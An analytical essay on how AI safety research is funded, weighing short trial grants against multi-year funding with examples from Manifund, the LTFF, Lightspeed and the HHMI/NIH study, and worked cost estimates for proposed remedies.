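Even a correct figure would measure only the money raised. Coefficient Giving's grant is good evidence that an informed funder has high hopes for Resolution, but the research it pays for has barely begun. Manifund also wouldn't be responsible for all the growth. Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund's staff, thought Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway, and that the regrant helped Timaeus start several months sooner and with more secure finances. Hoogland, by contrast, is fairly sure the regrant played a significant role in winning later grants, because other funders could see publicly who had backed the work and why. If Richardson is right, the $143,000 mostly helped Timaeus start sooner.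 That may be very valuable in a field moving this fast, but the large grant that came later doesn't by itself make it worth 53 times the price.

Manifund also chose Timaeus as its example because it had succeeded. The claim about the total budget could still hold, since one big enough success can justify a whole programme's spending. But the figure is a poor guide to what the next regrant will achieve, because most early projects never receive anything like $160 million.

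### Staged budgets for regrantors

Manifund plans to top up the budgets of promising regrantors, the people who make its grants, so a regrantor's first budget is in effect a trial. It argues that raising a good regrantor's budget is much easier than hiring and managing another professional grantmaker. Past regrantors have included well-known people in the field and less connected people Manifund considered promising. Becker was a regrantor in 2023, and by 2025 he worked at METR, which tests what AI systems can do.

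It takes a long time to see which grants were good. Almost three years passed between the first regrant to Timaeus and the grant to Resolution, but Manifund has to decide on top-ups within a funding cycle, so it must judge most grants by how promising they look at the time. It could use follow-on funding as an earlier sign of success, but that would encourage regrantors to pick projects that larger funders already like, whereas the programme exists partly to find projects those funders miss.

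## What short grants cost researchers, and the proposed remedies

Many grantees doubt that people work as well on six months' money as on two years', as the worked example of a trial grant assumed. Ryan Carey made the fullest case for longer grants in a short post on the EA Forum, apparently in August 2023. Individuals, even highly capable ones, usually got about 12 months of funding at a time, and Carey wanted funders to offer two to five years. Applicants and evaluators would spend less time on applications, and grantees could plan further ahead. Carey thought the biggest benefit would be career security, which people value more as they get older, especially if they are raising children. Grantmakers might overlook this because most of them have permanent jobs.

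Carey also argued that security could be cheaper to provide than higher pay or a nicer office. Some people had applied every year and never been refused, and they would probably return any money they didn't need, so giving them a longer grant would cost the funder little.

### When a grantee has to apply again

Another commenter in Carey's thread pointed out that someone on a one-year grant needs to have results to show after about six months, because decisions and payments are slow.

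Between January 2022 and April 2023, the LTFF's median response took 29 days, but the mean over its whole history was 54 days because a small number of applicants waited a very long time. A careful grantee plans for both a long wait and a refusal. One contributor to Wagner's thread on life as a grantee thought three months' warning was enough to find other work. Someone on a one-year grant who allows two months for the decision and three for a job search would need to apply by the end of the seventh month, or earlier if payment might be late.

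With the same allowances, a researcher on a six-month trial would have to apply after one month, when there is almost nothing to judge. If the researcher waits until the end, the reviewers can see all the work, but the researcher may have no income while they decide. The worked example leaves out this gap in income.

In the LTFF's September 2023 question thread, a reader complained that the fund's website still promised an answer within eight weeks, even though some applicants waited weeks longer and sent several emails. A fund manager called the criticism very fair. The shortage of money was making delays worse, because the fund was holding some applications until it could afford them and offering others to different funders. Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh (2023), in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, said they wanted to cut the median response time to about two weeks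 and answer 95% of applications within four.

Researchers sometimes wait for their money even after approval. A commenter called Elizabeth asked for a quick decision from Lightspeed Grants, a funding round that Oliver Habryka was running, and got an answer within a week, but two months later the money had not arrived. Elizabeth could manage without the money, but thought reliability mattered more than speed and that volunteers with demanding day jobs would struggle to provide it. Habryka said he had allowed funders a week to decide how much to give and through which evaluators, but that three weeks now looked more realistic.

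### People who stopped

The researcher porby misjudged the funding situation in 2023, applied late and was refused, which temporarily stopped porby's safety research. Porby was not at risk of going hungry and could tolerate a very uneven income with at least six months' warning. In the same thread, S.E. Montgomery wrote that job security had been "a huge reason" for leaving grant-funded work, and that other grantees often made the same complaint.

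The best-documented departure is harder to attribute to short grants. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (rmoehn, 2020) describes rmoehn's four years of trying to become an alignment researcher while based in Kagoshima, Japan. Paul Christiano, an established alignment researcher, paid for nine months of this work between January 2019 and January 2020. The LTFF and another fund then turned rmoehn down. The AI Safety Camp accepted rmoehn and chose rmoehn's proposal for one of its teams, but rmoehn could not cover living expenses during the camp.

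Rmoehn blamed nobody else. The results had not been obviously good enough for Christiano to continue, and rmoehn had moved between topics, wasted time and built too few relationships with people who could vouch for the work. A funder could fairly conclude that the trial had worked. But rmoehn also thought the biggest strategic mistake had been trying to produce results and get hired from the start, instead of first spending two or three years studying machine learning, which would have made the later work much faster. A grantee who must soon ask for more money has good reason to pursue early results in the same way. Rmoehn didn't leave the field for good, and has since been involved with Ashgro, which sponsors projects recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

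A commenter on *How to turn money into AI safety?*, a LessWrong post about how donors could usefully spend more, complained that a first grant was quite easy to get, but that the field had no real plan for supporting people in later years unless a lab hired them. They said a newcomer might need a year of study before starting a useful one-year project, and two years away could ruin their chances in their old career. The commenter was probably Adam Shimi, who received $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021 for a year of independent research while moving from theoretical computer science to AI.

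The same commenter thought the need to win the next grant also distorted people's choice of work. Everyone said they wanted textbooks and courses, but funders and employers judged people on research, so anyone who spent months on a textbook would have less to show at renewal. The commenter still did some mentoring, but had never kept up the larger projects, even those that seemed most important for the field.

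Matuschak's *Shadows of the future, after Michael Nielsen* describes a similar effect in science funding generally. Someone with two years of funding to try an unusual approach may never fully commit to it, because they will soon have to satisfy conventional funders again.

### How far one grant predicts the next

Steven Byrnes replied to Wagner that one grant is good evidence you can get another. He added that he had not left his old job until his first one-year grant was final, and that people whose grants end can usually apply for the kind of job they had before. Linch Zhang thought Byrnes's argument about getting another grant was weaker for first grants, but agreed that most independent researchers had skills that paid well elsewhere. Zhang still urged people on three-month or one-year grants not to consider them as secure as an ordinary job unless their funder had explicitly said they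 were.

Byrnes, writing in August 2022, allowed for two exceptions. A grantee might waste the money and get a bad reputation, or funding might fall generally, which Byrnes thought unlikely in the near future for effective altruism's major causes. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was among the movement's largest donors, collapsed that November. Soon afterwards the LTFF raised its funding bar to a level that, by its own ratings, would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022.

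Unlike employees, grantees in the United States generally can't claim unemployment insurance when their income stops. Byrnes found grant income considerably worse than the same amount in salary, even before counting benefits such as health insurance, mainly because an employer would have shared the payroll taxes. Rmoehn settled on $5,000 a month, which had to cover social insurance and savings for periods without funding.

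### The case against long commitments

Carey's proposal was popular, but one commenter, probably Manifund co-founder Austin Chen, set out to argue against it. The commenter said that a funder with $300,000 who promised it all to one senior person over three years would have nothing left in the second and third years for newcomers who might be better. The commenter also thought that the most secure workplaces, such as government offices and universities, were the least productive per person. Montgomery asked for evidence and replied that research had linked job insecurity to lower productivity and worse health. Montgomery added that short grants exclude good applicants too, including parents and people with large mortgages.

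Chen's other objection is harder to answer. Funders such as the LTFF and Manifund raised money to spend over the next year, and donors complained if a funder seemed to be holding on to it. In early July 2023 the LTFF had $992,870 in reserve, about as much as it had been spending each month, so it could hardly have guaranteed anyone a third year of funding.

Chen noted that American companies don't guarantee jobs for years either, since they can generally dismiss people at will. But a commenter called Larks pointed out that an employee who can be dismissed at two weeks' notice still expects to stay, whereas someone on a one-year contract has to reapply. Many people would rather have the job, even though the contract gives 50 more weeks of legal protection. This suggests that grantees may care less about how long their funding is guaranteed than about whether it continues by default.

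Aaron Scher had argued that long grants discourage people from switching to better projects, which matters most for junior people who are still moving around. Carey conceded that single-year funding seemed fine for people at the start of their careers, because they were more likely to need to switch, less likely to merit several years' money and, on average, less in need of security. Most recipients of trial grants are in this group. The remaining disagreement was mainly about what should happen after a trial has gone well.

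### Fourteen researchers or ten

During the LTFF's 2023 shortage, Parikh guessed that $100 now was about as useful to the fund as $140 in three months. Tyler Maule, a donor, found this hard to understand, because many of the grants waiting for money were stipends for six to twelve months. The fund could pay half of each stipend now and the rest once larger donors had come forward. If money was so much more valuable now, Maule would strongly prefer paying 14 researchers in instalments to paying 10 of similar quality upfront.

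A fund manager, apparently Zhang, answered that a year's grant was already "quite rough" for an independent researcher. If the fund moved to three-month grants, some people would leave for universities or companies, and many others would spend much of their time looking for work. Project leads would struggle to hire, and the fund might not be able to support a graduate student for part of a semester.

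Lost time alone wouldn't show that the LTFF was right. Fourteen people who each lost a fifth of their output would still do as much as 11 people working normally. Instalments would produce less work overall only if the average loss exceeded 29%, which could happen if enough people left altogether.

A better argument was that the second payment was uncertain. The manager was comparing $100,000 in the bank with $140,000 that a donor might be considering giving but had not mentioned to the fund. Maule accepted that this was a different question and that preferring the $100,000 made sense. The manager added that the LTFF could perhaps borrow against a firm promise, or at least plan around it. The two sides therefore agreed more than they first seemed to. A donor who wanted 14 researchers funded could have helped by committing to the later payment in writing.

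### What insecurity does to the worked example

In the worked example with an imperfect review, a trial gained the funder an average of about $11,000, and the first six months' work was worth an average of $38,000. If every researcher loses a fifth of that output to job-hunting, the cost is $7,600 per person and the average gain falls to about $3,000.

The trial does much worse if strong candidates don't apply. If half the strong candidates prefer a secure job and all the weak ones still apply, only one applicant in nine is strong, and the trial loses about $22,000 per person.

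| Imperfect review, with | Strong applicants | Average per person |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from insecurity | 20% | about +$11k |
| A fifth of trial output lost | 20% | about +$3k |
| Half of strong candidates staying away | 11% | about −$22k |

The whole gain disappears if about 17% of the strong candidates stay away, or if grantees lose about 28% of their output during the trial. Nobody seems to have measured either figure in AI safety. The second would be easier to measure, since a funder could ask its grantees how they spent their time. Losing strong candidates does more damage, but it is harder to measure because people who never applied don't appear in a funder's records.

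### Evidence from the life sciences

The best-known evidence on longer funding comes from biomedical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two US funders. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds scientists rather than projects, for five years at a time. Its first review is fairly lenient, and a scientist who fails a review gets two years of reduced funding. Standard grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) pay for specified projects over shorter periods, and the money stops if the agency doesn't renew them.

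The researchers compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with nearly 400 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the HHMI scientists and looked at how each person's output changed over time. HHMI funding appeared to raise the number of papers by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. It also appeared to produce 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited work from before the appointment. For a funder that relies on a few large successes, the additional top papers would far outweigh the additional flops.

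But HHMI may have spotted promise that the weighting could not capture. Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* makes this point about comparisons of HHMI and NIH scientists, and adds that even if the funding caused the success, it is hard to tell whether its length or its amount was responsible.

The result also applies poorly to first grants. HHMI chose scientists who already had laboratories, university posts and distinguished records, and losing a grant would rarely have left them without an income. So the study supports Carey's case for researchers who have proved themselves, but it provides little evidence about how long a beginner's trial should be. It does suggest that a funder who reviews people after a few months should be careful not to punish an ambitious project for failing early.

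### The proposed remedies

| Remedy | What changes for the grantee | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly grants that continue by default | No reapplication, but the money can stop soon | None reported in Carey's thread |
| Notice period | Time to find work after a refusal | None reported in Carey's thread |
| Reduced final year | Income falls in steps | HHMI |
| Bridge loan or advance | Money during a slow decision | Lightspeed, informally; Lightcone Commons |
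| Stated odds of renewal | Better planning | Lightspeed, for pending applications only |
| Multi-year grant after a track record | Fewer applications | HHMI; Centre for Effective Altruism, briefly |

Chen suggested a monthly grant that continues by default. The funder and grantee would roughly agree on what the work should produce, and the grantee would send regular updates instead of a full application. Grantees could then expect to stay on, as ordinary employees do, without the funder committing years of money. This needs attentive grantmakers, and Elizabeth, who liked the idea, noted that the field was already short of them. Monthly payments could also raise grantees' taxes in some countries. Linda Linsefors wrote in Wagner's thread that Sweden exempts such stipends from tax only if the funder pays them as a lump sum.

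Montgomery proposed longer grants that either side could end with notice. In the worked example, about 70% of the people in the trial fail the imperfect review, so a month's paid notice for each of them would cost about $5,800 per person funded, even if they spent the whole month looking for a job. The average gain would fall from $11,000 to $5,000, which is still more than the $3,000 that remains if everyone spends a fifth of the trial job-hunting. A month's notice would therefore be worth paying for if it stopped people from job-hunting during the trial. Two months' notice would turn the gain into a small loss, unless it also attracted more strong applicants.

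A commenter suggested a reduced final year for organisations, so that a $1 million grant would automatically be followed by $200,000 the next year. This resembles HHMI's two-year wind-down. An individual on a small stipend may not be able to live on a fifth of last year's income, so a few months at full pay would probably help more.

Bridge loans address only the problem of delay. Elizabeth suggested a formal system of advances, run as a charity or paid for by the grantmakers whose delays made it necessary. Habryka had already offered advances to some people waiting for Lightspeed money and hoped eventually to pay within a day or two. The direct grants at Lightcone Commons now serve much the same purpose, but unlike borrowers, recipients owe nothing if they are later refused funding.

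Telling applicants their odds costs a funder almost nothing. Habryka was willing to give Lightspeed applicants his estimate of their chances, which for some was above 95%. Porby wanted similar estimates for future grants but doubted that funders could produce them cheaply. A funder could at least publish its past renewal rate. It could also say what a grantee would have to achieve for renewal. One committee did this in part when it offered Josh Jacobson a second payment conditional on a satisfactory report. Another commenter thought that good management and a continuing relationship with a grantmaker could give most of the benefit of a three-year grant, and that Open Philanthropy sometimes came close to this. One of its grantees disagreed and said that since the collapse of FTX, few grantees knew what would earn them more money or when they would hear back.

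The most direct remedy is the one Carey asked for, multi-year grants for people who have already done good work. The Centre for Effective Altruism briefly offered two-year renewals to organizers of local effective altruism groups. James Herbert, who described the scheme in Carey's thread, said the Centre ended the renewals because it was unsure of its own funding.
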